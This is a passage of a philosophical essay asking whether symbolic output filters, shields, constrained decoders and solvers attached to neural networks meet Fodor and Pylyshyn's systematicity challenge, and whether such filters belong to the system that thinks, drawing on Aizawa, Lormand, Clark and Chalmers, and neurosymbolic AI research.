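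Hadley seems right that the comparison has to be even-handed. But if we hold enough of a system's details fixed, almost anything about it becomes necessary. A mind that works from a list containing all four sentences is bound to have all four, but the list doesn't explain why it has them. So although Hadley shows that necessity doesn't distinguish the two architectures, he doesn't show that a network explains systematicity merely because its wiring guarantees it.

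This matters for filters because they can make a result necessary. A well-trained driving network might never output "green, clear, not forward", but a constraint layer makes that output impossible. If necessity alone were the standard, a filter would have a strong claim to meet it. But the filter guarantees that outputs obey the rules, whereas the challenge concerns which thoughts a system is able to have.

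### Testing filters on the four-sentence language

Let a be John, b the girl and R loving. Suppose that a network reads short stories about the two of them and has four output units, which give the probabilities that aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb are true in the story. Only aRb and bRa matter here. The network has learned to tell whether John loves the girl but not whether she loves him, so its bRa unit stays close to zero whatever happens in the story. Fodor and Pylyshyn call such a network "aRb sighted but bRa blind", and they say that minds are not like this.

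A filter that only rejects outputs cannot supply what Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. If it permits all four sentences, it removes nothing. If it removes some combinations and rescales the probabilities of the rest, as a semantic probabilistic layer does, any combination the network gave a probability of zero stays at zero. Real networks rarely output exactly zero, so suppose that for a story in which John loves the girl, the network gives aRb (John loves the girl) a probability of 0.97 and bRa (the girl loves John) 0.01. Suppose also that its engineers want the system to report bRa more often, so they add the rule aRb ⇒ bRa.

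| John loves the girl | The girl loves John | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.0097 | 0.244 |
| yes | no | 0.9603 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0.0003 | 0.008 |
| no | no | 0.0297 | 0.748 |

The most probable combination is now that neither loves the other, so the system no longer reports that John loves the girl, which was the one thing the network could detect. The probability of bRa has risen from 0.01 to about 0.25, but it rises by that amount whenever the network outputs 0.97 and 0.01, whether or not the girl in the story loves John.

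A filter that repairs outputs can do what the engineers wanted. If it settles aRb first and then adjusts bRa, it turns bRa on whenever aRb is on. We can try it on four kinds of story.

| In the story | Correct report | Network alone | With the repairing filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| They love each other | aRb and bRa | aRb | aRb and bRa |
| Only John is in love | aRb | aRb | aRb and bRa |
| Only the girl is in love | bRa | neither | neither |
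| Neither is in love | neither | neither | neither |

The network alone and the filtered system each get two of the four cases right. The filter corrects the report on the mutual love story but makes the report on John's unrequited love wrong. When only the girl is in love, the system still fails to report it, because its bRa output is copied from its aRb output and carries no separate information about her feelings.

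The rule links two assertions, but systematicity is a link between two abilities. Under the rule, if John loves the girl, then she loves him, which is false of plenty of people. Under systematicity, anyone who can represent that John loves the girl can also represent that the girl loves John. A person with both abilities will often believe only one of the two sentences. She needs both abilities even to understand that John's love is unrequited, because this is the thought that he loves the girl and that it is not the case that the girl loves him.

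More ingenious rules wouldn't help, because a filter that receives only the network's outputs can't distinguish two stories that produce the same output. Here the network responds identically to a story in which only the girl is in love and one in which nobody is. If its bRa unit differed slightly between them, say 0.02 against 0.01, a filter could magnify the difference, but then the network would already have distinguished the stories. A filter could add the missing distinction only if it had its own access to the problem, as a sudoku solver has to the clues. Given a symbolic version of the story, a solver might infer that the girl loves John. The combined system would then have the ability, but the network itself would still lack it.

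The repairing filter also depends on the engineers providing a bRa unit. Without that unit, there would be no variable to include in the rule, and the filter couldn't create one. So the filter doesn't explain why a system with aRb also has bRa. The engineers recognised that the two sentences belong together and built a unit for each, much as Block's programmers did the thinking behind his machine's replies. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already found this building policy insufficient, and adding a filter doesn't supply the missing mechanism.

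The filter also doesn't favour systematic patterns over unsystematic ones. The engineers could replace aRb ⇒ bRa with ¬bRa, which means "never bRa", and the same software would enforce it equally reliably. Attached to a network that could report all four sentences, this filter would create the gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn say minds don't have. They complained that any collection of connected nodes is a possible network, just as any collection of items is a possible list. Likewise, any consistent collection of rules is a possible specification, the formal statement of what a filter has to enforce.

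A grammar seems more promising, because it describes sentences as having parts. Suppose the network writes its reports as text, and constrained decoding enforces a grammar in which a sentence consists of a name, R and a name, and the only names are a and b. The system never writes "abR" or a fifth sentence, because the grammar can't generate either. Goodale and Mascarenhas wanted to know why the minds in their example have these sentences, no more and no fewer. The grammar explains why the system has no more, but not why it has no fewer, since a network that writes aRb after every story also obeys the grammar.

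One could also give the network output units for the parts of sentences, so that no sentence needs its own unit: John as lover, the girl as lover, John as loved and the girl as loved. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a proposal of this kind and found that it doesn't represent which parts go together. All four units come on if John and the girl love each other, and also if each loves only himself or herself, so a filter that receives these four values can't distinguish the two cases. The designer can restore the distinction by returning to the original list, with one unit per sentence, or by letting the parts combine into larger expressions, which is constituent structure.

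In the terms of the dilemma, then, the filtered network fails to explain systematicity. The alternative is that the network implements a classical system, but the story-reading network doesn't carry out the filter's operations. It passes numbers to a filter that runs after it. So the alternative isn't available to the network's engineers, though they might be happy to accept it, since they added symbols on purpose and have no stake in connectionism as a theory of the mind.

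### What a filter can supply

A filter can supply a limited kind of inferential coherence. Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss the inference from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" to "turtles are slower than Ferraris". Suppose a network has one output unit for each ordered pair of such things, and the engineers write one general rule: for any x, y and z, if x is slower than y and y is slower than z, then x is slower than z. A program can generate every particular case from this rule, so adding snails requires new units but no new rule. The filtered system will never output two such premises without their conclusion.

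The filtered system will also respect consequences of its rules that nobody wrote down. If it outputs that snails are slower than turtles, turtles than rabbits and rabbits than Ferraris, it has to output that snails are slower than Ferraris, even though the rule relates only three things at a time. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. The filter rules out the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn found implausible, at least among the sentences the system outputs.

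However, the guarantee covers only sentences that have an output unit, and it doesn't constrain how the network gets from one internal state to the next. It also doesn't ensure that the system draws the conclusion. When both premises are on and the conclusion is off, some filters turn a premise off instead of turning the conclusion on, as the semantic probabilistic layer did with John's love. Either change makes the output consistent, but a system that drops a premise hasn't made the inference.

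For the inference about turtles to be sound, "slower than" must also mean the same thing in both premises and the conclusion. Fodor and Pylyshyn press this point against Smolensky, who allowed meanings to vary somewhat with context. The filter uses the same symbol in every case of the rule. But the network computes each unit's activation separately, and it might have learned to turn on the turtle-rabbit unit in response to speed and the rabbit-Ferrari unit in response to size. The filter would still enforce the rule on these units.

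### Classical systems can have gaps too

A defender of filters could reply that this test is unfair. The test counted against the filter because the same software can enforce "never bRa", but a classical system can have the same gap. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede this in a footnote, where they divide the names of a symbolic language into two groups and allow only one group in first position. If only a is in that group and both names are allowed in second position, the grammar for the four-sentence language produces only aRa and aRb. A mind with this grammar could think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Yet its representations would have constituents, and its processes could be sensitive to them, so it could meet both conditions for being classical.

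Phillips reports that Aizawa's book concludes from the possibility of such grammars that classical theories don't explain systematicity either, by the standard that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument requires. The book takes this standard from cases in the history of science, such as the explanation of why planets sometimes seem to reverse direction in the sky. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre could account for the reversals by adding that each planet also moves around a smaller circle, but they had no independent reason to add it. If the Earth and the other planets all circle the Sun, the reversals follow from their changing positions. To explain systematicity, a connectionist has to add that minds contain only the right sort of network, and a classical theorist has to add the same about grammars. On Aizawa's view, neither has an independent reason for the addition, just as the astronomers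 had none for the smaller circles.

Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that symbolic systems are systematic by default. A grammar with two groups of names is more complex than a grammar with one, so anyone who proposes it needs to give a reason for the added complexity. This reply is reasonable, but it relies heavily on a small difference, a single extra category. Some theorists wanted more than a default. Goodale and Mascarenhas mention that Steven Phillips and William Wilson later turned to category theory, a branch of mathematics, to define the symbolic theories that must be systematic.

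Evidence about children could also favour the simpler grammar. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's evidence that children never go through a stage in which phrases like "the girl" have one internal structure as subjects and another as objects. But this evidence is about which grammar people have, so it supports the classical theorist's extra assumption without showing that the theory can do without it.

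Aizawa's objection weakens the challenge. If classical theories also need an extra assumption, their advantage over networks may be a matter of degree, and a connectionist with a well-supported assumption about wiring or learning might match it. It doesn't help the filter, though. Aizawa complains that nobody had an independent reason to believe in the smaller circles, but the reversals did at least follow once the circles were added. When the engineers add aRb ⇒ bRa to the story-reading network, the ability to represent that the girl loves John doesn't follow. A defender of the filter also can't appeal to a default, as Goodale and Mascarenhas do for symbolic systems. "Name, R, name" gives all four sentences unless someone complicates it, whereas a filter without any rules leaves the network's gaps as they are. The rule that creates a gap is also shorter than the rule meant to close one.

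Phillips raises the possibility of a theory that combines classical and connectionist components, each making up for the other's limitations. Fodor and Pylyshyn also leave some room for this, since one option they list for connectionists is to give up on networks as a general account of cognition and keep them for particular processes, probably statistical inference. A network with a filter might look like a theory of this sort. But according to Phillips, Aizawa warns that such a theory must also explain why the work divides where it does. In the story-reading system, it divides where the engineers attached the filter, and the network alone works out who loves whom.

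## Does the filter itself compute in the classical way?

A filter can't give a network abilities that the network lacks, but the filter could still be a small classical machine. Fodor and Pylyshyn's two conditions concern what a machine does while it runs, so a filter doesn't meet them just because engineers write its rules in logic and call it the symbolic component. Some filters keep the engineers' formula in memory and read it each time they run, while others are built from the formula but no longer contain it. Being a computer program doesn't show that a filter is classical either, since the network is also a program.

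### Compiled circuits

Before the driving rule (green ∧ clear) ⇒ forward is applied to the car, Bortolotti and colleagues turn it into a clause, a list of statements joined by "or": the light isn't green, or the road isn't clear, or the car goes forward. They write the clause in DIMACS, a standard text format for logic solvers that numbers the variables. If green, clear and forward are variables 1, 2 and 3, the clause is the line `-1 -2 3 0`, where a minus sign means "not" and the zero marks the end. A compiler then converts this line into a circuit of additions and multiplications.

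The compiler meets both conditions. It reads an expression, finds its parts, and treats all clauses of the same form alike. But it finishes before the car moves. On the road, the circuit calculates something like 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.2) + (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6), and no step reads a formula. The words "green", "clear" and "forward" are only labels on the circuit's inputs, just as they are on the network's output units.

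Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss a very similar case in a footnote. The computer scientist Dana Ballard had designed networks that prove theorems, and a mechanical procedure that builds them from a set of node labels. The labels affect this procedure but not the finished network, just as they affect the compiler but not its circuit. A compiled circuit also looks rather like a network, since it consists of simple units that pass numbers along fixed connections.

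A defender of the circuit can correctly reply that compiling a rule doesn't disqualify it, because Fodor and Pylyshyn let a classical machine have its rules wired in. Only the expressions the machine transforms have to be explicit. The circuit evaluates combinations such as "green, clear, not forward", each of which is a list whose parts have their own meanings.

The philosopher Eric Lormand defends this way of reading lists in *Connectionist Languages of Thought* (1991). Smolensky had proposed that a network could represent a cup with coffee by activating a set of nodes, including one for an upright container and one for a hot liquid. Lormand replies that the two nodes together should then mean "upright container and hot liquid". He counts this combination as a complex symbol because it has other symbols as literal parts and its meaning depends on theirs. By the same reasoning, "green, clear,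 not forward" is a conjunction with three parts.

So the circuit arguably meets the first condition, but barely. A list of this kind can express "and" and "not" but no other way of combining statements. It cannot express "the light is green or the road is clear", or the "if … then" of the circuit's own rule, which exists only in the wiring.

The circuit does worse on the second condition. The tape machine uses a single operation to get from any expression of the form P&Q to P, but the driving circuit works on three fixed inputs. The rule (wet ∧ dark) ⇒ slow has the same form as the driving rule, yet the engineers would have to compile it separately. Similarly, a link from an "A&B" node to an "A" node doesn't create a link from "C&D" to "C".

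### What a flat list leaves out

A list of true and false statements also cannot show which part plays which role. Giving the story-reading network separate units for lovers and loved ones had the same problem. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, a system represents the beliefs that John loves Mary and that Bill hates Sally by six active features, such as John as agent and Mary as patient (the one acted on). The same six would be active if John loved Sally and Bill hated Mary.

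One can fix this by combining more information in each feature, for example by having one for "agent of a loving of Mary". Fodor and Pylyshyn object that the system would then need about as many basic features as a language has sentences. They cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. Even these richer features don't represent nesting, in which one whole thought is part of another. "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" and "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary" would still activate the same features.

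Lormand's reading of the coffee example has the same problem. He writes the meaning of the active nodes as HotLiquid(x) & BurntOdor(x) and so on, where x is whatever is in the cup. The list of active nodes supplies the "and", but none of the nodes corresponds to x. If a hot cup of tea is on the table next to a cold, burnt-smelling coffee, both nodes should be active, although no single thing is both hot and burnt-smelling.

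Engineers who build constraint layers usually encode the roles in the variables. Bortolotti and colleagues fix all the variables in advance, each with a name and a meaning. This causes no problems with one light and one road. At a junction with two lights and two lanes, they would need separate variables for the left light and the right one, and the circuit would treat these as no more related than any other two inputs. Researchers often don't need more than this, because the rules in their datasets are simple. According to Buleshnyi and colleagues, a typical rule for annotating street videos is that something labelled as an animal can't also be a traffic light.

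### Shields and stacks

A shield needs a memory as well as a list of present facts. The shield for the hot-water tank has to track the water level and how long the valve has been in its current position. Once a program has compiled the rules into a finite automaton, the shield can track both by storing only the number of its current state. State 417 might mean that the tank holds 50 litres and the valve has been closed for two seconds, and state 88 might mean the same with 51 litres, but the two numbers share no part that means "closed for two seconds".

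Lormand discusses a borderline case from the philosopher Martin Davies, a drinks machine that takes four kinds of token. Round tokens produce coffee and square ones tea, while red tokens add milk and blue ones don't. Davies argued that the tokens have syntactic structure because one mechanism responds to shape and another to colour. Lormand disagrees because a token's shape and colour aren't separate pieces of it. The number 417 wouldn't have syntactic structure on either view, because the shield looks up the whole number in a table and no mechanism responds to just the part of its meaning that concerns the valve.

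Engineers could store the level, the valve position and the time separately, but the result would be another flat list. The original rule in temporal logic has much more structure. Engineers would only have to add two terms to each half of the formula to make the valve stay put for five seconds instead of three. But the running shield would not change until a program had rebuilt the automaton and recomputed the safe states.

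A decoder that tracks nested brackets comes much closer to the classical model. In the small grammar of bracketed sums, the texts `(x`, `((x+x)` and `(((x+x)+x)` each consist of an opening bracket followed by a complete expression, so the next token can only be a plus sign. The parser applies the same operation regardless of the expression's length, much as the tape machine gets from P&Q to P however complex P is.

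The grammar itself may be compiled into tables, but this doesn't count against the decoder. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that a classical program for parsing sentences must explicitly represent their structure, while its grammar can be implicit. They also mention stacks as an example of conventional symbol processing. And they point out that one can give a Turing machine more tape without changing how it computes, whereas a finite automaton gets more memory only through new states and connections. In the same way, a decoder with a longer stack can handle deeper nesting by the same rules, but an automaton that tracks brackets ten deep needs new states for the eleventh. (They don't rest their main case on this, and a real stack is finite too.)

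The doubt that the symbols on a stack mean anything can be answered, because Fodor and Pylyshyn count representations of symbols as representations of the world, and a stack symbol can stand for a piece of text, such as an unfinished expression. A stronger reservation is that the decoder keeps so little information. To find the next permitted token, it has to record that an expression is complete, but not what the expression contained. After `((x+x)+` its stack can be the same as after `(x+`. It doesn't have to keep the constituents, as a parser that builds a full tree of the sentence does. Many grammars, such as one for dates or for the four-sentence language of aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, don't involve nesting. A decoder for such a grammar can do without a stack, and it is then no more classical than the shield.

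### Formulas that the filter keeps

A filter can also store a formula and work on it directly instead of compiling it away. Buleshnyi and colleagues repair a network's outputs with two solvers, RC2 for yes-or-no variables and Z3 for quantities. Z3 can take a formula such as "if V₁ > 2V₂ + 0.2 or V₄ < 0.8, then V₂ + V₄ > 0.5 and V₃ > 0.8", where an "if … then" contains an "or" and an "and", each of which joins two conditions.

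Solvers for yes-or-no variables typically rely on a rule that applies to every clause. If all but one of a clause's members are false, the remaining one must be true. Such a solver infers 3 from `-1 -2 3 0` when 1 and 2 are set to true, and it uses the same rule to infer 9 from `-7 -8 9 0` when 7 and 8 are set to true. The clauses are part of the solver's data, and their form determines what it does with them, so the solver meets both conditions.

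A solver and a compiled circuit can nevertheless permit exactly the same combinations. Fodor and Pylyshyn make a similar point about Turing machines. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other by following an explicit description of it, while the machine it simulates may have all its rules wired in. Their outputs match, so one has to look inside to see which machine's rules are written out explicitly.

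Buleshnyi and colleagues use propositional formulas, which are about particular variables and never begin with "for every x". The solvers can still be classical, because the tape machine's expressions, such as "A&B", are also propositional. But using propositional formulas limits what the solvers can represent, because the smallest parts of these formulas are whole statements. First-order logic also divides statements into relations and the things they relate.

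One example of what this further structure makes possible is a type-checker, a program that tests whether each operation in a piece of code receives the kind of data it works on. One of its rules is that if f turns a P into a Q, and a is a P, then f(a) is a Q. The rule holds for any P and Q, including complex ones such as "list of dates". If f turns a number into a date and a is a number, the checker accepts f(a) but rejects a(f). The two expressions have the same parts in different roles, like "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John".

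### Adding a fourth person

Suppose a network reads family histories and reports who is whose parent and who is older than whom. Its engineers want to enforce the rule that every parent is older than their child. There are three people, Ann, Bob and Cal.

In propositional logic, the engineers need a separate variable for each statement. Three people form six ordered pairs of two different people, so there are six variables for parenthood, six for age, and six clauses. If variable 1 is "Ann is Bob's parent" and variable 7 is "Ann is older than Bob", the first clause is `-1 7 0`, no part of which means Ann or parenthood.

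In first-order logic, one formula is enough: ∀x ∀y (Parent(x, y) ⇒ Older(x, y)), where ∀ means "for every". When the network reports Parent(Ann, Bob), the checker matches this against the formula, substitutes Ann for x and Bob for y, and requires Older(Ann, Bob).

When Dee joins the family, the engineers add outputs for her to the network. The propositional filter then needs 12 new variables and six new clauses, for totals of 24 and 12. For a hundred people, it would need 9,900 clauses. Until the engineers add the new clauses, the filter will accept an output that makes Dee both Ann's parent and younger than Ann. If they forget only the clause for Dee as Cal's parent, the filter will enforce the rule when Cal is Dee's parent but not when Dee is Cal's. It would then have the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn say minds don't have. A solver that keeps the clauses in memory can't fill the gap,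 because it can't derive a clause about Dee from clauses about other people.

The first-order checker needs only the new name. If the network outputs Parent(Dee, Ann), the checker substitutes Dee for x and Ann for y without changing the formula. Lormand draws the same contrast with another example. A system that can match general rules to particular cases can deal with both coffee in a cup and tools in a shop using only one rule: whoever wants something should look for the container it is in. Without such rules, it would need a huge store of separate information about every case.

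The engineers could have a program generate the propositional clauses from the general formula so that none is forgotten, but the formula would then be a blueprint again, and the filter that runs would contain only the clauses. This is often a sensible choice, because a filter doesn't have to be classical to work well, and compiling a fixed set of clauses into a circuit lets a semantic probabilistic layer calculate exact probabilities.

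### A verdict on each filter

| Filter | What it works on while running | Does one operation cover every case of the same form? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional rule compiled into a circuit | A flat list of statements and their probabilities | No, each rule has its own wiring | Barely classical |
| Shield compiled into a finite automaton | A state number and a flat list of present facts | No, the table lists each transition separately | Barely classical |
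| Decoder with a stack | Unfinished phrases, nested to any depth that memory allows | Yes, for phrases of any length | Mostly classical, though it can forget what finished phrases contained |
| Solver that keeps propositional formulas | Clauses or nested formulas | Yes, for any clause or formula of the right form | Classical, but with whole statements as its smallest parts |
| First-order solver or type-checker | Expressions with roles, nesting and variables | Yes, including for things that nobody had named when writing the rule | Fully classical |

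Even the filters at the bottom of the table are classical only as checkers of outputs. The first-order checker makes a real inference from Parent(Dee, Ann) to Older(Dee, Ann), based on the form of the premise. But it begins only after the network has turned the text into names and relations. If the network gets the relation backwards and Dee is actually Ann's daughter, the checker will still infer that Dee is older. Whether the checker's classical operations are part of the system's thinking depends on whether the system includes the checker.

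## Is the filter part of the system that thinks?

One argument for counting the filter is that we judge people by what all their parts do together. We don't conclude that a person can't do logic because her retina can't. The driving network and its filter are likewise parts of one car, and only the filtered output reaches the controls. Anyone who wants to judge the network alone has to justify leaving out the filter, without simply assuming that the network is the part that thinks.

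However, this argument sets no limit on what counts as part of the system. The car's brakes affect what it does at least as much as the filter does. Including the filter but not the brakes requires a criterion for what belongs to a thinking system, and the label "neurosymbolic" may seem to provide one.

### What the label "neurosymbolic" claims

The symbolic component that Marcus describes in Claude Code has conditions nested 12 levels deep inside a deterministic loop. He traces the design to "classical symbolic AI", but here "classical" refers to the engineering tradition of pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky. Marcus claims that this component makes Claude Code work better, though he doesn't compare it with a version without it. He doesn't claim that the component gives Claude Code's thoughts constituent structure.

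His academic work is similar in this respect. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call the field a "broad church" and include any framework that combines or supports neural networks with reasoning mechanisms. In a footnote they ask whether adding a Python interpreter counts in the same way as adding a solver for logical formulas, and they leave the question open. They come closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's concerns when they call the substitution of variables and symbols a hallmark of logical reasoning. Because language models have trouble with such reasoning, they infer that a reliable system has to contain a separate solver. They don't say that adding the solver makes the system's cognition classical, and they don't cite Fodor and Pylyshyn.

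*A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, uses a stricter definition: a neurosymbolic system must have explicit symbols with well-defined operations, and these operations must take a direct part in learning or inference. A language model that only looks up documents or calls a tool doesn't qualify. It has to produce something like a query or a program, which a symbolic component then runs or checks. The definition also covers constraint checking and shields, so the driving network with its filter would still be neurosymbolic.

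The label therefore doesn't settle what belongs to the thinking system, and wasn't designed to. Srinivasan, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Neural Generation with Applications to Lead Discovery in Drug Design*, distinguish unified systems, in which one kind of machinery does everything, from hybrid ones with separate neural and symbolic parts. They write that interest in hybrids continues for practical rather than theoretical reasons. Engineers can build hybrids from existing modules and maintain them more easily, but neither advantage is a reason to think the modules form one mind.

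Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is among the prominent researchers who doubt that adding symbolic parts is a good idea. He argues that methods which exploit more data and computing power have repeatedly beaten hand-built knowledge. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, he says that adding a symbolic element is "probably a mistake". His advice is about what to build, so it doesn't bear on how to describe an existing hybrid.

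Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, goes further in Communications of the ACM's *Neurosymbolic AI*, denying that networks need any special mechanism for manipulating symbols. He adds that people don't have discrete symbols either, only patterns of neural activity. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that these patterns may implement symbols. LeCun does want networks to reason, probably by satisfying constraints, and he doesn't mind if others call this neurosymbolic.

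### Operations on representations

Fodor and Pylyshyn offer a more useful criterion. At the cognitive level, where a system's states represent the world, its architecture consists of the basic operations that both take in and produce these states. They compare these operations to what a user's manual describes.

The driving filter seems to pass this test, because it receives probabilities for combinations such as "green, clear, not forward" and produces new probabilities for the same combinations. The brakes fail it because they turn a signal into friction.

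But Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing about the representational states *of an organism*. There is usually little doubt about which states are a person's own. Applying the phrase to an engineered system assumes we already know which states belong to it, which is the question here. A postal sorting machine also gets from one representation to another when it reads the address on an envelope and prints a code for the delivery route, yet it isn't part of the mind of whoever wrote the address.

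Another difficulty is whether the filter counts as "basic." A computer's basic operations are the ones its manual lists as available to every program, not the programs a particular user has installed. A general solver that a system could apply to any problem would be basic in this sense, but a circuit for one rule about green lights looks more like an installed program.

Whether the filter's states and the network's states belong to one system seems to depend on whether the system goes on to use what the filter produces. The person who wrote the address uses what she remembers but never uses the sorting code. Since use comes in degrees, we can order hybrid systems by how much the symbolic result affects later processing.

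### From a veto to a symbolic search

Suppose the network that reads family histories reports that Dee is Ann's parent and that Dee is younger than Ann.

With a **final veto**, the checker blocks the report and the system outputs nothing. The network goes on to the next history just as it would have if the report had gone through, and if the engineers removed the checker, only the people reading the reports would notice. (Constrained decoding and shields go slightly further, because the permitted token or action affects the network's later input.)

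The checker could also **send its verdict back to the model for another attempt**. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes this design for planning. A language model suggests a plan, and a set of critics evaluates it. "Hard" critics check whether the plan is correct, for instance whether each action is possible at that point in the plan. "Soft" critics judge matters such as style, and may themselves be language models. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system can return it. Otherwise, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt and the model tries again.

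The criticism can be as brief as "No, try again", or it can describe one or all of the errors or suggest a replacement for part of the plan. The brief version adds little to a veto, since engineers could get much the same effect by having the model write many plans and discarding the bad ones. A description of the error adds more because it can guide the model's revision. If a critic points out that step four lifts a block with another block on top of it, the model can move the upper block first.

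Kambhampati and colleagues report that up to 15 rounds of feedback raised the success rate to 82% in Blocks World, a standard planning problem about restacking blocks. When the names of the actions and objects were disguised, the rate reached only about 10%. Disguised names make no difference to a conventional planning program, so they presumably didn't make the plans harder to check, but they did make it harder for the model to come up with plausible ones. The models tested are now old, and current ones may do much better. But the result illustrates that, in this design, critics can ensure that an accepted plan is correct, while finding one still depends largely on the network.

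When a symbolic filter sends criticism back to the network, it affects the system's later thinking but may not make that thinking any more classical. The network processes the criticism like any other text, and nothing guarantees that its next attempt depends on the criticism's logical form.

The checker has a much better claim to be part of the system's cognition if the system stores the symbolic result and reasons from it. Suppose the network correctly reports Parent(Dee, Ann), and the checker infers Older(Dee, Ann) and adds it to a stored list of facts. The next page says that Ann is older than Bob. Given the rule that "older than" is transitive, the checker infers that Dee is older than Bob, although the text never says so. Later the network reads that Dee and Bob disagreed, and that the elder of the two kept the house. If the list is part of its input, the network can work out that Dee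 kept the house.

The case for a hybrid cognitive architecture becomes strong here. The checker's inferences depend on the form of structured expressions, its conclusions serve as premises for further inferences, and the network uses those conclusions to interpret new sentences. Without the checker, the system would never form the thought that Dee is older than Bob, and it might misunderstand who kept the house. Some of the system's steps from one thought to the next are therefore classical, though the network's own steps may not be.

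Srinivasan and colleagues describe a method called language models with logical feedback. Its symbolic reasoner uses prior knowledge to deduce new constraints, which change the language model's context, and also checks what the model generates. In their own system for designing drug molecules, a symbolic specification guides the language model in advance and is later used to reject unsuitable molecules. The specification is more plausibly part of the system's thinking when it guides the model than when it is used to reject molecules.

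In the last arrangement, **a symbolic search calls a network**. Scientific American's article gives the example of AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a Go grandmaster. The tree of possible positions in Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ entries, too many to search, so a network predicts which moves are promising and the search concentrates on those. If either part is peripheral here, it is the network, so it would be odd to describe the network as the thinker and the search as a filter on its output.

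Claude Code, as Marcus describes it, also has a symbolic loop around a network. But code that controls a network is part of the thinking only if it represents something about the problem. AlphaGo's search does this because it operates on representations of board positions. If a branch in a programming agent's code only handles a lost internet connection, it affects when the language model runs but represents nothing about the user's program. Marcus gives the number and depth of the branches but not what they represent, so we can't tell from his figures how much of the code takes part in the agent's thinking.

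A filter also doesn't need to send feedback to the network to be part of the system that thinks. The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao built a system in which a network recognises objects in a scene and a symbolic algorithm answers questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. The algorithm comes last and sends nothing back, yet it does the relational reasoning. Mao told Scientific American that a purely neural system would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, and that hers needs a tenth as many. This is some evidence that the algorithm does reasoning that a network would otherwise have to learn.

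Mao's algorithm uses what the network recognised to produce a new thought, whereas a veto only stops a thought from having an effect. Kambhampati and colleagues complain that one-way pipelines, in which a language model only translates problems for a solver, shouldn't be called "neurosymbolic". But by Fodor and Pylyshyn's criterion, such a pipeline has a better claim to include classical cognition than a loop that returns only "No, try again".

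### Notebooks, pencils and vetoes

Philosophers have long argued about a similar boundary in people. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, compare three ways of finding out whether a shape on a screen fits into a socket. One person rotates the shape in her imagination, another presses a button that rotates it on the screen, and a third uses a brain implant that rotates it as fast as the computer would. The implant seems to be as much a part of thinking as the imagination is, and the button differs from the implant mainly in its location. Tetris players often rotate a piece on the screen to find out whether it fits. This takes them about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, compared with about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate it in the imagination.

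Clark and Chalmers conclude that if a process would count as cognitive inside the head, it also counts outside. They apply this to memory using the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as other people recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. His case is clear, they say, because he consults the notebook whenever it is relevant, has easy access to it, automatically accepts what he reads there, and consciously accepted the information in the past. They are less sure that the last condition is necessary.

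A final veto easily meets some of these conditions, since it applies to every output and nobody has to look anything up. The acceptance condition is harder to meet. The car's controls automatically act on the filtered output, but the network never receives the verdict, so it can't accept it. Clark and Chalmers also describe a two-way interaction between a person and her tool, while a final veto works in only one direction. The stored list of facts about Dee's family is much more like Otto's notebook.

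Imagining the filter inside a head doesn't settle whether it is part of the system that thinks. We call it self-control when something in a woman's brain keeps her from stepping into traffic because she has seen a car coming, but we don't call it thinking when a cramp keeps her on the pavement. The filter resembles self-control in that it responds to what the network's output represents, but its fixed circuit works very differently from a person's restraint. Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, identifies a general problem with arguments that rely on similar functions. They either imply that too many things are cognitive or leave open how detailed the similarity has to be.

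Adams and Aizawa reject this whole approach in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, arguing that regular interaction between two things doesn't make one part of the other. They open with a joke about a pencil that thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. They also point out that the neurons controlling a muscle interact with it constantly but aren't part of it. The muscle comparison fits a final veto well, because the network drives the filter much as neurons drive a muscle. Connecting the filter to the network, however closely, doesn't by itself make the filter part of the network's cognition or part of a larger mind.

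Adams and Aizawa think that a process counts as cognitive because of its own nature. They admit that psychology has no established theory of this nature, but they propose that cognition must involve non-derived content, which is meaning that doesn't depend on social convention. A white flag means surrender because people agree that it does, whereas a thought about surrender doesn't get its meaning from an agreement.

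This proposal doesn't neatly separate the network from the filter. It seems to exclude the filter, since "green" means green in the formula only because engineers said so, but engineers also chose the labels on the network's outputs. And the network makes the number that the filter receives for "green" rise and fall with real traffic lights. On theories that base meaning on causal connections of this sort, the filter's symbol might have non-derived content.

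Adams and Aizawa also argue that brains process information differently from devices such as phones and DVD players, and mention language and face recognition as things only brains can do. Neural networks now do both, so these examples are outdated, but the demand for a criterion is still reasonable. Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that their objections fail, and that their account threatens the extended mind thesis only when combined with implausible further claims.

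Adams and Aizawa seem right that coupling isn't enough to make something part of a mind, because otherwise the car's brakes would be part of the car's mind. This is a bigger problem for the veto than for the stored list of facts. The checker uses the list to derive new representations from old ones, so one can defend the list by more than how often the system consults it, but the veto has no comparable defence.

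Even if the extended-mind argument succeeds, a filter could be part of a cognitive system without making the rest of it classical. Otto's notebook is full of sentences, which have constituent structure, but a connectionist could accept that the notebook is part of his memory and still believe that his brain is a network without symbols.

### Do people have output filters?

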